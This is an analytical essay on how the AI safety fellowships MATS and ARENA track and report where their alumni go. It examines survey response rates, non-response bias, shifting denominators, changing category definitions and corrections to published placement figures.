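# How AI safety research fellowships track where their alumni go

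## What the fellowships do and why they record where alumni go

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several short training programs, often called fellowships and funded largely by philanthropy, bring people into the field from software engineering, academia and policy. Participants are called fellows during the program and alumni after they leave. Each run of a program is a cohort, usually numbered, as in MATS 8.0 or ARENA 7.0.

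The programs also keep track of where their alumni go, and several publish the result, often as a single percentage. What they record is a placement: the job, course of study or other position that an alumnus holds, or has accepted, on the day the program asks or looks. The two main programs, MATS and ARENA, differ a good deal in length and purpose, and a placement does not mean quite the same thing for both. (Other research and policy fellowships publish figures too.)

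### MATS

MATS is a nonprofit research fellowship that has run since late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley, California, and in London. For years its name stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, so its earlier reports call the fellows "scholars". Each fellow works full-time for ten to twelve weeks on a research project under a mentor, usually a researcher at an AI company, a safety nonprofit or a government institute. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, the mentor gives the fellow at least an hour a week, and a research manager on the MATS staff follows the project and helps when it stalls. Fellows submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

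Mentors are often also possible employers. In the group mentored by Anthropic researchers, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows try some out for about a week, and from the second week each fellow works with the researcher who pitched their project.

The Summer 2026 cohort, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, was the largest MATS had planned. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the cohort a year earlier. The current cohort, the program's first in autumn, runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. MATS describes it as part of a shift to three fellowships a year.

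According to an unsigned analysis hosted outside the MATS website, about 2,200 people applied to MATS for Summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. This is consistent with the 4 to 7 percent acceptance rate that MATS quotes in its advice to applicants. For Winter 2023–24, MATS had 429 applicants and took 63 fellows. In two and a half years, the applicant pool has grown about fivefold while the cohort has roughly doubled.

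After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months of funded research with continued mentoring. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's written and presented work. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) said that about 75 percent of fellows go on to the extension, and estimated that it makes up about 60 percent of all the time fellows spend with the program. Most fellows are therefore still with MATS when the main program ends, which affects any record of what they do next.

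MATS describes its fellowship as a way to produce research and launch long-term careers in AI safety. In an older account of how the program does good, it explained that fellows could join existing organizations, found new ones, or continue as independent researchers. In more recent calls, MATS talks about training "researchers and founders", and the program now has a track for people who want to start organizations.

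### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that houses several safety organizations and other training programs. Participants spend most days working in pairs on set programming exercises. The current edition, ARENA 9.0, runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026 and begins with an optional week on the fundamentals of neural networks. The next weeks cover transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and methods for interpreting what goes on inside them, then reinforcement learning, then testing models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Participants spend the last week on a small research project. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, whereas MATS will pay its Winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month.

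ARENA 8.0, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for ARENA 7.0. Twenty-seven people started the course and 26 finished. Fewer than one in twenty applicants started, so ARENA is about as selective as MATS. It expects to accept around 30 people for the edition after ARENA 8.0.

ARENA judges itself by whether it finds good participants, teaches them, brings them into the safety community, and speeds up their move into safety work. Only the last criterion concerns placement, and it covers both alumni who become engineers at safety organizations and those who enter another fellowship, such as MATS. MATS recommends ARENA to applicants who need to build technical skills. Entering another fellowship is a good outcome for alumni of a five-week course. It is less clearly a good outcome for MATS alumni, because MATS aims to launch careers and they are still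 preparing for one.

The starting points also differ. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety work or another safety fellowship. If one of them later holds a safety job, they may have returned to what they were doing before.

### The four destinations

Alumni mostly end up in one of four kinds of place, and the homepage of MATS has an example of each.

- **Frontier lab**, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic as a research scientist.
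- **Safety nonprofit or company.** Marius Hobbhahn, of the Winter 2022–23 cohort, runs Apollo Research, a safety organization in London that he and others founded after meeting at MATS.
- **University.** Johannes Treutlein, of the Summer 2022 cohort, began a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.
- **Government.** Joseph Bloom, of MATS 5.0, heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

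MATS chose these people for its shop window, so they illustrate the categories and are no guide to how many alumni fall into each.

Frontier labs are an awkward category because the same company employs people in safety roles, which aim to make AI systems safe, and in capabilities roles, which aim to make them more powerful. The fellowships' training qualifies people for both. ARENA acknowledges in its admissions policy that the skills it teaches apply to general AI development as well as to safety, so its first selection criterion is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety. MATS tells applicants that it wants people committed to alignment, security and responsible governance, "not just a general career in AI", and describes its only goal as reducing catastrophic risk from AI. If a graduate goes to OpenAI to make models more capable, a general coding school would count that as a success,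 but a safety fellowship has, by its own standards, spent donors' money making worse the problem it set out to reduce.

Safety work is not always easy to tell apart from capabilities work, even for the person doing it. In an earlier alumni survey by MATS, one person who ticked "working/interning on AI capabilities" described a job that included both alignment and pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. Safety research can also make models more useful, and MATS tries to teach fellows to weigh that risk as part of their research judgment. A record that lists only the employer's name leaves out these details.

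### Who uses the figures

The programs present alumni outcomes mainly to applicants. MATS's call for its Winter 2027 cohort includes a "track record" with the number of alumni, their publications, and the shares who work in AI safety or security and who have founded startups. Its Summer 2026 call opened with an invitation to launch a career and gave alumni outcomes before the stipend. ARENA's call for its current edition names employers and fellowships that alumni have gone on to but gives no percentage.

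Applicants would rather know the odds for people like themselves, which a percentage of all alumni doesn't show. In the Winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 38 percent of fellows had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, while 28 percent had a PhD or were working on one, and these two groups face different job markets.

Funders use the figures to judge whether their grants worked. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has supported both programs. The stated purpose of Open Philanthropy's £817,200 grant to ARENA was contributing directly to AI alignment "in technical roles", so the record of what ARENA's alumni do is an obvious test of whether the grant worked.

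In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger presented MATS as an early bet that compounded. He recalled that it began as a side project of some students, with a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and a first cohort of five fellows. He contrasted this with the program's present size and the large share of alumni who, according to MATS, now work full-time in AI safety and security. (A footnote discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December.) The share supports part of his argument, because it shows that many people who went through MATS work in the field. But MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants, and those it accepts might well have found such jobs without it, so a count of jobs can't show how much the program helped.

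Coefficient Giving has also surveyed people at AI labs and safety organizations, along with promising people early in their careers, about what shaped their career paths. The surveys, described in its *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, asked them to list, unprompted, the four things that had influenced them most, which could include a partner or plain curiosity. Placement figures instead start with a program and track the jobs its alumni take.

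Program staff are the third group of users, and they benefit most from learning about poor outcomes. The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions draws on an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 that covers employers, publications and later funding. It is part of a wider effort to evaluate how the program chose its Summer 2026 fellows and to inform the design of the autumn cohort. It recommends continuing the survey and treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact, since engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

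Alumni surveys can also affect how much a program pays its fellows. After Summer 2023, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have come. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, compared with the $40 they had received, and 35 percent said they would have come for nothing. MATS then paid the next cohort $30 an hour, which freed money for about 18 more fellows. MATS noted that the survey missed people who had never joined because the stipend was too low.

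### Five choices behind a placement figure

Any percentage reported for where alumni go depends on five decisions: whom to count, how to learn each person's outcome, when to record it, how to sort the jobs, and what number to divide by.

Deciding whom to count can be difficult. ARENA's report on its eighth edition gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and the number of people selected as 35 in another. Eight of the 35 could not come, so 27 started, and one of them left partway through. Some people attend MATS more than once. Thomas Larsen, for instance, was a fellow in both the Summer 2022 and Winter 2023 cohorts, so he counts as one person or two participants, depending on the rule. A program can also leave out recent cohorts, whose members have had little time to find work. In its Winter 2027 call, MATS bases its employment share only on alumni who finished before 2026.

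A program can learn where its alumni go by surveying them or looking them up. ARENA surveys participants on the last day, while they are all still there, so everyone who finishes responds. A survey sent years later gets answers only from those who reply. Public-profile tracing (reading LinkedIn pages, personal sites and staff lists) also covers alumni who don't reply, but a job title such as "research engineer" rarely shows whether someone works on safety or capabilities.

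The same person can correctly be placed in different categories depending on when the outcome is recorded. Treutlein, the PhD student in the list above, has worked at Anthropic since 2024, so a 2023 record would list him under universities and a 2025 record under frontier labs. Larsen went from MATS to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, then founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. Because MATS has an extension phase, an outcome recorded on the last day of its main program will often be another stay at MATS.

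If the categories for alumni have to add up to 100 percent, a fellowship needs a rule for people who fit two of them. MATS's homepage lists Cody Rushing under Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and describes him as an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin who works with Redwood on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. He could go under either university or nonprofit.

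The last step is to calculate the placement share, which is the number of alumni with a given outcome divided by the size of the group they are measured against (the denominator). In an invented cohort, 30 people start and 27 finish. A year later, 18 of the finishers answer a survey, and 15 of those hold safety jobs. The share is 83 percent of those who answered, 56 percent of those who finished, and 50 percent of those who started. The last two figures count everyone who did not reply as having no safety job, so they are probably too low. The first assumes that the nine finishers who did not reply did as well as those who did, so it is probably too high.

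## Who answers a follow-up survey: the MATS alumni analysis of 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and fewer than half answered. MATS published its analysis that September, reporting the response rate alongside the results, and later openly corrected one figure, so readers can work out how much the missing answers matter.

### The survey

MATS had deliberately waited before judging careers. When it reported on its Summer 2023 cohort in December 2023, a reader asked which fellows the team was most excited about and said a donor would want to know whether the program produced impactful people. MATS replied that a fellow's research and career were hard to judge until 3 to 12 months after the program, and that it had begun to survey earlier cohorts.

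The analysis covers the four cohorts from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran the first as a small work trial with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows for the second cohort, its *Winter 2023* lists 58 for the third, and the fourth had 60.

Seventy-two alumni answered, a response rate of 46 percent according to MATS, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The cohort sizes are consistent with that total, since the last three add up to 149 and the small first cohort would account for most of the rest. By comparison, 264 of 1,451 graduates, or 18 percent, answered the University of Washington's survey of people who earned doctoral or professional degrees in 2024–25 (*UW Alumni Survey Results*).

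The questionnaire was long. MATS asked alumni about their current work, any job applications and how far they got, their publications, and how much the program had contributed to each. Alumni could also report other outcomes, such as founding an organization. They rated parts of the program, described their career plans, and said what further support would help them. MATS suggested spending up to five minutes on the career plans question alone.

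### What the 72 alumni reported

The main results are below. The head counts are the whole numbers out of 72 that match each percentage.

| Answer | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Conducting alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% | 49 |
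| Had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews | 54% | 39 |

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. MATS added the first two rows together and reported that 78 percent of respondents were doing alignment or control work. The figure includes people on the safety teams of frontier labs, who generally chose the first option, and 21 people working on their own, whose answers don't show whether anyone was paying them. The remaining 16 respondents were doing something else. One alumnus described a postdoc on topics outside alignment and said they still thought about alignment research in their spare time.

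The number 78 appears a second time in the analysis with a different meaning. MATS reported that for 78 percent of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That would be 56 of the 72 respondents, but only 49 had published anything on alignment, so the percentage must refer to those 49, of whom 38 would make 78 percent. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers share their work. MATS gives its share as 45 percent, which also fits a total of 49 people, since 22 of 49 is 45 percent and no whole number of people out of 72 is. Neither unstated change of denominator affects the overall picture much.

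MATS also asked alumni whether the program had hurt any of the outcomes they reported, such as their career capital or publications. Many answered no. MATS published seven critical answers but did not say how common such complaints were. A former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another would have spent more time learning to code without MATS, but guessed that their total programming time would have been about the same. A third said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took time away from research. One had slightly strained relations with their PhD supervisor by leaving for a while to do unrelated work. Another feared that attending once would make it harder to get in again. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 percent sure that the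 change was for the better. The harshest answer came from someone who found the experience slightly negative overall and left feeling out of place in the AI safety community.

### Why 64 percent is not a placement rate

MATS reported that 64 percent of alumni who got past the first round of interviews and shared more details had accepted a job offer. The figure leaves out alumni who did not get past the first round and those who did not share more details, so it is not the share of all alumni who found work.

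Of the 72 respondents, 39 had applied for a job and got past the first round. Some or all of those 39 told MATS how the application ended, and 64 percent of those who did said they took a job. That is at most 25 people, if all 39 answered, or about 35 percent of respondents and 16 percent of the roughly 157 alumni. If only 25 answered, it is 16 people, or 22 percent of respondents.

The 35 percent isn't a placement rate either, because people can find work without interviewing. Thirty-five respondents were working or interning on alignment, ten more than the largest number who could have reported accepting an offer. One respondent was co-founding an AI safety company and another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College with an idea from MATS, and neither would need to apply for a job. The question about current work can also leave out jobs that people have accepted but not started. One alumnus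 wrote that they would pause their PhD in June to join Anthropic. This report counts that as a placement at a frontier lab, although the alumnus was still a student when they answered.

The survey also covers whether MATS helped people get through the interviews. Forty-nine percent said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38 percent said it had given them credentials an employer could recognize, and 8 percent said it had not contributed. These figures are alumni's own estimates of the program's influence and don't measure where people went.

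### What the missing answers allow

MATS correctly presented the 78 percent as a share of respondents. Any claim about all alumni has to account for the roughly 85 who did not answer.

Fifty-six respondents were working on alignment. The share among all 157 alumni would be 36 percent (56 out of 157) if none of the 85 non-respondents were, and 90 percent (141 out of 157) if all of them were. These are the worst-case bounds, and narrowing them would require more than the survey answers.

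The same calculation works for any survey. Suppose a program surveys *N* people, *n* of them answer, and *k* of those who answer have the outcome of interest. Then:

- lowest possible share = *k* / *N*
- highest possible share = (*k* + *N* − *n*) / *N*

The distance between the two bounds is the share of people who did not answer, (*N* − *n*) / *N*. For the MATS survey it is 54 percentage points, and it would still be 54 points if MATS had surveyed ten times as many alumni and 46 percent had replied. A program that wants its bounds to be ten points apart needs a response rate of 90 percent. The bounds on every other result in the MATS survey are also 54 points apart. The share working or interning on alignment, excluding independent researchers, could be between 22 and 76 percent, and the share who had published could be between 31 and 85 percent.

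The total of 157 is an estimate based on a rounded response rate of 46 percent. Any total from 155 to 158 would give the same rounded rate, and the bounds change by less than one percentage point across that range.

Some of the 85 almost certainly worked on alignment and some almost certainly did not, so it helps to calculate the total under assumptions between the two extremes.

| If this share of non-respondents worked on alignment | the share of all alumni would be |
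|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% (the same as respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Anyone who quotes 78 percent as the share of all MATS alumni is choosing the fourth row, usually without noticing.

### Why the answers may lean one way

The gap between that row and the true figure is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer have different outcomes from people who don't. It equals the share who did not answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups. If half of the non-respondents worked on alignment, their rate would be 28 points lower than the respondents' rate. Because 54% did not answer, the published figure would be about 15 points too high (0.54 × 28).

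The bias probably runs in that direction because an alumnus with a job in AI safety has good news to report, is likely to be in touch with MATS staff already, and may want to help a program that helped them. Someone who failed to find a job may not want to tell the people who selected them, and someone who has left the field may reasonably think the survey no longer concerns them. The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions makes the same assumption about the 2025 MATS survey, which received 123 responses. When a respondent skipped a question, the analysis counted the blank as a "no". This is cautious for a single question, but it doesn't correct for people who never opened the survey.

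Other factors could have the opposite effect. People with demanding jobs at a frontier lab or in government have less time for a long questionnaire, and some may not be free to describe their work. Alumni who are looking for work have a reason to reply, because MATS asked what support would be useful. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations, and 46 percent wanted more connections to research collaborators. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and was starting to doubt that they could make a difference. So the survey did reach some alumni who had struggled, though we can't tell whether they replied at the same rate as the others.

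I think the upward bias is probably stronger, because success in the field and staying in touch with MATS are so closely linked. But this is a judgment about motives, and a program could replace it with evidence using modest resources.

### How a program could test for it

The easiest way to test whether people who don't reply differ from those who do is to send reminders and note when each answer arrives. Suppose 85 percent of the people who reply to the first email work on alignment, but only 65 percent of those who reply after a third reminder do. The share among people who never reply is probably lower still, because they have more in common with late repliers than with early ones. If early and late answers are similar, the published figure is easier to trust. Reminders also raise the response rate, which narrows the worst-case bounds whatever the answers are.

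A program can also use application data to compare respondents with other alumni. Among respondents to the 2024 survey, 40 percent had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40 percent had a master's and 20 percent had a PhD. In the Summer 2023 cohort, 37 percent had at most a bachelor's, 40 percent had or were working on a master's, and 23 percent had or were working on a PhD. The categories differ slightly, but the figures give no sign that people with one level of education were far more likely to respond than people with another. This is only weak evidence that respondents' careers are typical, since people with the same degree can have very different careers.

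Tracing a sample of the non-respondents gives the most direct evidence. MATS could pick 30 of the 85 at random and look up their public profiles. For example, if 18 of the 30 (60 percent) worked on alignment, the same rate among all 85 would give 51 people. Adding the 56 respondents who work on alignment would bring the total to 107 of 157 alumni, or 68 percent. Sampling only 30 people gives this estimate a margin of error of roughly eight points, for a range of about 60 to 76 percent, compared with 36 to 90 percent from the survey alone.

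The lookups will contain mistakes, because job titles can be vague and an independent researcher may have no employer's page. MATS could measure these mistakes by also looking up some of the respondents and comparing the results with their survey answers. Publications need less guesswork, since MATS could search for papers and forum posts by all 157 alumni and check the 68 percent figure directly.

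When a reader of the 2024 analysis asked how many alumni had gone to frontier labs in any role, MATS replied that the survey data were incomplete and that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, which was usually public. MATS gave a figure of about 80 percent of alumni in its call for Summer 2026. That is close to the survey's 78 percent, but it can't confirm the earlier figure because it comes from a later count of a much larger group.

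### The correction to the capabilities figure

After publication, MATS corrected the share of respondents working or interning on AI capabilities from 7 percent to 1.4 percent, or one person out of 72. It had originally listed five such people. According to the erratum, two of them did not finish the program before Winter 2023–24 and so fell outside the four cohorts. Two others first filled in the survey in September 2024, after MATS had collected the answers it used for its statistics. For transparency, MATS kept all three alumni from the four cohorts in its list of job descriptions.

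MATS also calculated that counting the two late respondents would bring the share to 3 out of 74, or 4.1 percent. It called this figure misrepresentative because the 74 leaves out several other alumni from the same cohorts who also answered in September or later. The objection is sound, since adding only the late respondents who work on capabilities would inflate the share. A consistent rule would either stop at the original date or add everyone who answered late. If eight people had answered late in all, for example, adding all of them would give 3 out of 80, or 3.8 percent.

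MATS gave an earlier figure in the discussion of its May 2024 report on the Winter 2023–24 cohort, where it put the share of surveyed alumni working on capabilities at 3.7 percent. It added that one of them had joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as they could.

| Who counts | Share in capabilities work |
|---|---|
| Alumni surveyed by spring 2024 | 3.7% |
| As first published, with two people from outside the four cohorts | 7% |
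| Four cohorts, original survey date | 1.4% (1 of 72) |
| Four cohorts, plus two late respondents in capabilities work | 4.1% (3 of 74) |

The highest value is five times the lowest, a difference of only four people. In a small group, a few people can change a small percentage by a large factor. The same two late respondents would have lowered the 78 percent only to 76. For a safety fellowship, the small percentage also measures the more sensitive outcome.

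The erratum also allows a crude comparison of early and late answers. One of the 72 people who answered on time worked on capabilities, as did two of those who answered from September on, a group of unknown but apparently small size. Alumni in capabilities work may have been slower to reply to a program that hoped they would do something else. The two late respondents may equally have taken those jobs over the summer, or MATS may have contacted them because it already knew where they worked, and three people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

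The corrected figure of 1.4 percent is a poor guide to all alumni. Three out of 157 is 1.9 percent, so if the first of the three was still in capabilities work that September, the true share across the four cohorts was higher than 1.4 percent, even without looking up any non-respondents.

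## When the outcome is recorded: ARENA's surveys on the last day

ARENA asks participants about their careers on the last day of the course, and nearly everyone replies. Fewer than half of MATS alumni replied when asked months or years after their program. Most ARENA participants have had no time to find a job by the last day, so their answers mainly describe what they intend to do.

### How the surveys work

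ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last day, covering the same topics so that staff can compare the answers. Participants rate their skills and confidence out of ten, answer multiple-choice questions and write comments, and staff sort the comments into themes and count them. Participants also fill in a two-minute form every day, but ARENA bases its published reports mostly on the two longer surveys.

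On the final day, participants also report whether they have a full-time safety job that starts within four months, are in a hiring process, are applying, or plan to apply later.

Nearly everyone responds to the surveys. ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished its eighth edition and all 29 in the seventh. Individual questions sometimes get fewer answers. In ARENA 5.0, 23 of 28 participants named the most valuable thing they had gained, while ARENA reported a career status for 27 of them.

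Early reports were less precise. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, covers the May and June 2023 course, when about 16 people answered an exit survey. It lists what participants planned to do next, such as returning to university, joining a short research fellowship, seeking grants for independent research, or applying to labs and safety organizations. It gives no head counts, and participants could be doing several of these at once. Soon after the course, OpenAI hired one participant for a team that evaluates dangerous capabilities, and another reached the final interview rounds at DeepMind. O'Rourke and McDougall did not expect to learn much from such hires so early, partly because many participants were undergraduates who would not have jobs for at least a year or two.

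### Career status in each edition

The table gives the figures for every edition with a published report. ARENA does not appear to have published one for its third edition, which had 11 participants in early 2024. ARENA 9.0 is still running.

| Edition | Participants | Confirmed full-time role | In a hiring process | Applying | Planning to apply | Not planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
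| 2.0 (May–June 2023) | about 16 answered | no count | no count | no count | no count | no count |
| 4.0 (Sept–Oct 2024) | 33 | 4 | no count | 24 applying or planning | | no count |
| 5.0 (Apr–May 2025) | 28 | 8 | no count | 13 | 6 | no count |
| 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 | 8 | no count |
| 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | 29 | none reported | 4 | 14 | 11 | 1, in the summary only |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

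ARENA changed what it counted in the columns between editions, although they look alike. The second column of results is the most misleading. It shows two people in hiring processes for ARENA 6.0, four for ARENA 7.0 and six for ARENA 8.0, but the ARENA 6.0 figure includes only processes that participants had started as a result of the course. The later figures include every hiring process. ARENA noted separately that the course had led to one of them in ARENA 7.0 and two in ARENA 8.0. On the narrower definition, the numbers are at least two, then one, then two.

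The definition of a confirmed role also changed. In the summary of its report on the fourth edition, ARENA wrote that four participants had full-time safety roles at the end of the course. Later in the report, it wrote that the same four had secured positions that would start within four months. Someone who takes five weeks' leave from a safety job to attend a course is in a different position from someone who is about to start a safety job.

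For ARENA 5.0 and 6.0, the category covered offers "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" full-time work in technical AI safety, so a researcher returning to an existing safety job counted the same as a software engineer with a first offer from a safety organization. In ARENA 5.0 the offers were mainly for research scientist jobs and doctoral places, so a PhD student could count as having a confirmed full-time position. The ARENA 8.0 report no longer mentions continuing work, but ARENA has not said whether it now excludes people who return to existing roles.

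ARENA also describes the roles variously as "AI safety", "technical AI safety" and "AI alignment", sometimes for the same group of people. In ARENA 8.0 this affects the one participant who had no plans to apply. ARENA lists this person as not planning to pursue safety roles, but according to its summary they were heading for work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity. With a slightly wider category, ARENA could have reported that all 26 participants were headed for safety work.

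The categories also sometimes overlap. In ARENA 6.0 they add up to at least 29 for a group of 27. Twenty-three people were applying or planning to apply. Four people had offers, but only three of them were outside the 23, so the fourth was still looking at other jobs. That leaves one other person who wasn't applying or planning to apply, so at least one of the people in a hiring process must also be among the 23. Adding up the columns to get the share of participants "on their way" into safety work will count some people twice.

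### The six offers at ARENA 8.0

Six of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 (23 percent) had a confirmed full-time position in AI safety. All six had received their offers before the five-week course began, as ARENA stated in its summary and again in a note at the end, so the survey shows no confirmed full-time offers received during the course.

The course may still have helped the six. Most of the eight people with offers in the fifth edition also had them from the start, and ARENA wrote in its report on that edition that they came largely because the material would help them do those jobs better. Five weeks of practice in testing models could well make someone more useful in their first months at a safety organization. A count of placements doesn't measure that benefit, because it would have included the same six people even if they hadn't taken the course.

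It would help to know the backgrounds of the six. The cohort included eight people from safety work or a safety fellowship and eight doctoral students. If the offers went mostly to the eight with safety experience, ARENA was further training people already in the field. If they went to people from outside the field, six newcomers had found safety jobs before taking the course meant to prepare them for one. ARENA surveys everyone before the first day, so it could ask about offers then and publish the answers alongside those from the last day.

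Another six participants were in hiring processes on the last day, and two of them said that the process was a direct result of being at ARENA and its London office. ARENA called these two cases "counterfactual placements". A counterfactual placement is a job that someone would not have got, or not so soon, without the program, but neither participant had been offered a job. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that the course led to the interviews, so "counterfactual interviews" would have been an accurate name. Such interviews do not always lead to jobs, and more than a third of the alumni who gave MATS details of such a hiring process in 2024 had not taken a job from it.

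ARENA's percentages leave out the one person who left partway through. Including them would lower the share with confirmed jobs from 23 to 22 percent if they had no safety job, or raise it to 26 percent if they had one. The choice makes little difference with only one departure, but it could matter a lot for a longer or remote program.

ARENA described the cohort's outcomes as "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". According to the last-day survey, six people were already in that pool when they arrived, two had interviews they credited to the course, and the rest did not yet know their outcomes. ARENA expected a fuller picture over the following months, as applicants heard back. It allows four months for a confirmed job to start, a period that ends on 26 October 2026.

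### Why the number of confirmed jobs varies

ARENA 7.0, which ended in February 2026, had no confirmed roles to report. Four of its 29 participants were in hiring processes, one of them as a direct result of the course. Nearly all the rest were applying or planning to apply, but ARENA gave two slightly different totals. The body of the report lists 14 people applying and 11 planning to, a total of 25 (86 percent of the cohort). The summary gives 24 (83 percent), plus one person who worked on alignment part-time and did not plan to go full-time. The body most likely includes that person among those planning to apply, since both versions add up to 29 with the four in hiring processes.

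ARENA's staff called ARENA 7.0 arguably the most successful edition of their 2025 grant period, despite the lack of confirmed jobs. Participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, the highest score up to then, and reported large gains in skill. ARENA 8.0 scored lower on enjoyment, at 8.8, but had six confirmed jobs. The number of confirmed jobs is therefore a poor measure of how good the course was, since it would rank ARENA 8.0 above ARENA 7.0.

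The number probably depends more on whom ARENA admits. ARENA 5.0 had eight alignment researchers among its participants and eight confirmed roles. ARENA 8.0 had eight people from safety work or fellowships and six confirmed roles. In ARENA 7.0, which included many software engineers hoping to change careers, only three participants were already safety researchers. ARENA 6.0 fits less well, with one alignment researcher and four people with offers. The reports also describe participants' backgrounds differently, and four cohorts are too few to establish a pattern. But people who already work in a field are more likely to have their next job in it settled, and ARENA's accounts of when the offers arrived support this explanation.

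The ARENA 4.0 report listed four confirmed roles, but ARENA did not say when the offers were made. The four may have had their offers before they arrived, as most did in the next edition. One reader welcomed four new people in AI safety "thanks to the program" and asked how it had got them through full hiring processes in about four weeks. The reader also noted that ARENA had received £245,895 from Open Philanthropy for that edition. That is about £61,000 per role, but the figure is only meaningful if the course led to the roles.

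Across the five editions from 4.0 to 8.0, ARENA reported 22 confirmed roles among 143 participants, or 15 percent. All six roles in ARENA 8.0 and most of the eight in ARENA 5.0 (so at least five) predate the course. Participants could therefore have obtained at most 11 roles while they were at ARENA, equal to 8 percent of participants. The true number may be much lower, because the timing of the four roles in ARENA 4.0 and the four in ARENA 6.0 is unknown.

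### What a complete response is worth

Surveying participants on the last day avoids the nonresponse that made the MATS survey hard to interpret. Everyone who finished ARENA 8.0 answered, so the worst-case bounds on the share with a confirmed job are both 23 percent, while the bounds on each result of the MATS survey were 54 points apart. The survey also takes little staff time, because the participants are all in one building and staff don't have to send reminders or look people up.

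Surveying participants on the last day also gives staff answers in time to improve the next edition. After ARENA 4.0, participants told staff that the end of the course felt abrupt. For ARENA 5.0, staff made the last week a careers week as well as a project week, with talks from employers and one-to-one conversations with alumni who worked in safety, and have kept that format since. If ARENA had waited a year to ask, it would have run at least two more editions before learning of the problem.

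Asking early helps ARENA avoid missing replies, but leaves it uncertain about what participants will do later. Suppose ARENA surveyed the same 26 people again in June 2027. If the six with offers took up their jobs and nobody else found one, 23 percent would be working in safety. If everyone with a plan to work in safety succeeded, 96 percent would be. That 73-point range is wider than the one MATS was left with after more than half its alumni failed to reply. Both programs lack information about most of their people, but MATS could have looked its alumni up, whereas the later outcomes of ARENA 8.0's participants did not yet exist on the program's last day.

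Participants' intentions do little to narrow the range because they hardly vary. In each of the last four editions, all but one participant had a safety job, was in a hiring process, was applying, or planned to apply. The exception in ARENA 5.0 is a person whose status ARENA did not give. In total, that is 106 of 110 people, or 96 percent. A program can't use such similar answers to predict which cohort will do better or which participants will need help.

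The figure would probably be high whatever the course achieved. ARENA selects for people likely to pursue AI safety, so it has already turned away most of those who would answer differently. Participants fill in the survey at the end of five weeks among safety researchers, just after a week of careers talks. Their hosts have paid for their stay and will read the answers. Participants can still be sincere about their plans, but many people later give up plans they were sincere about.

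ARENA measures one kind of intention both before and after the course, by asking participants how confident they are, out of ten, that AI safety is the right field for them.

| Edition | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 7.7 | 8.2 | +0.5 |
| 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 | +0.5 |
| 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | +0.7 |
| 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | +0.4 |
| 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | +1.3 |

These ratings are better evidence about the course than the career categories are, because they show where people started. Average confidence rose in every edition, most of all in ARENA 8.0, where the cohort included many academics from other fields and began with the lowest score. The averages conceal some declines. Two participants in ARENA 4.0 became less sure that safety was right for them, and ARENA rightly counted that as a useful result, since a short course lets people find this out without committing much time. The ratings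 don't measure whether participants find work in the field, however, and ARENA noted after its seventh edition that the job market in technical AI safety remained highly competitive.

### When intentions meet the job market

In the discussion under the ARENA 2.0 report, one reader remarked that ARENA seemed to have trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers. McDougall answered that the team had selected strongly for people familiar with alignment, and that the median participant estimate of their own chance of pursuing a career in technical safety was over 70 percent. He added that such data might not reflect what people would do.

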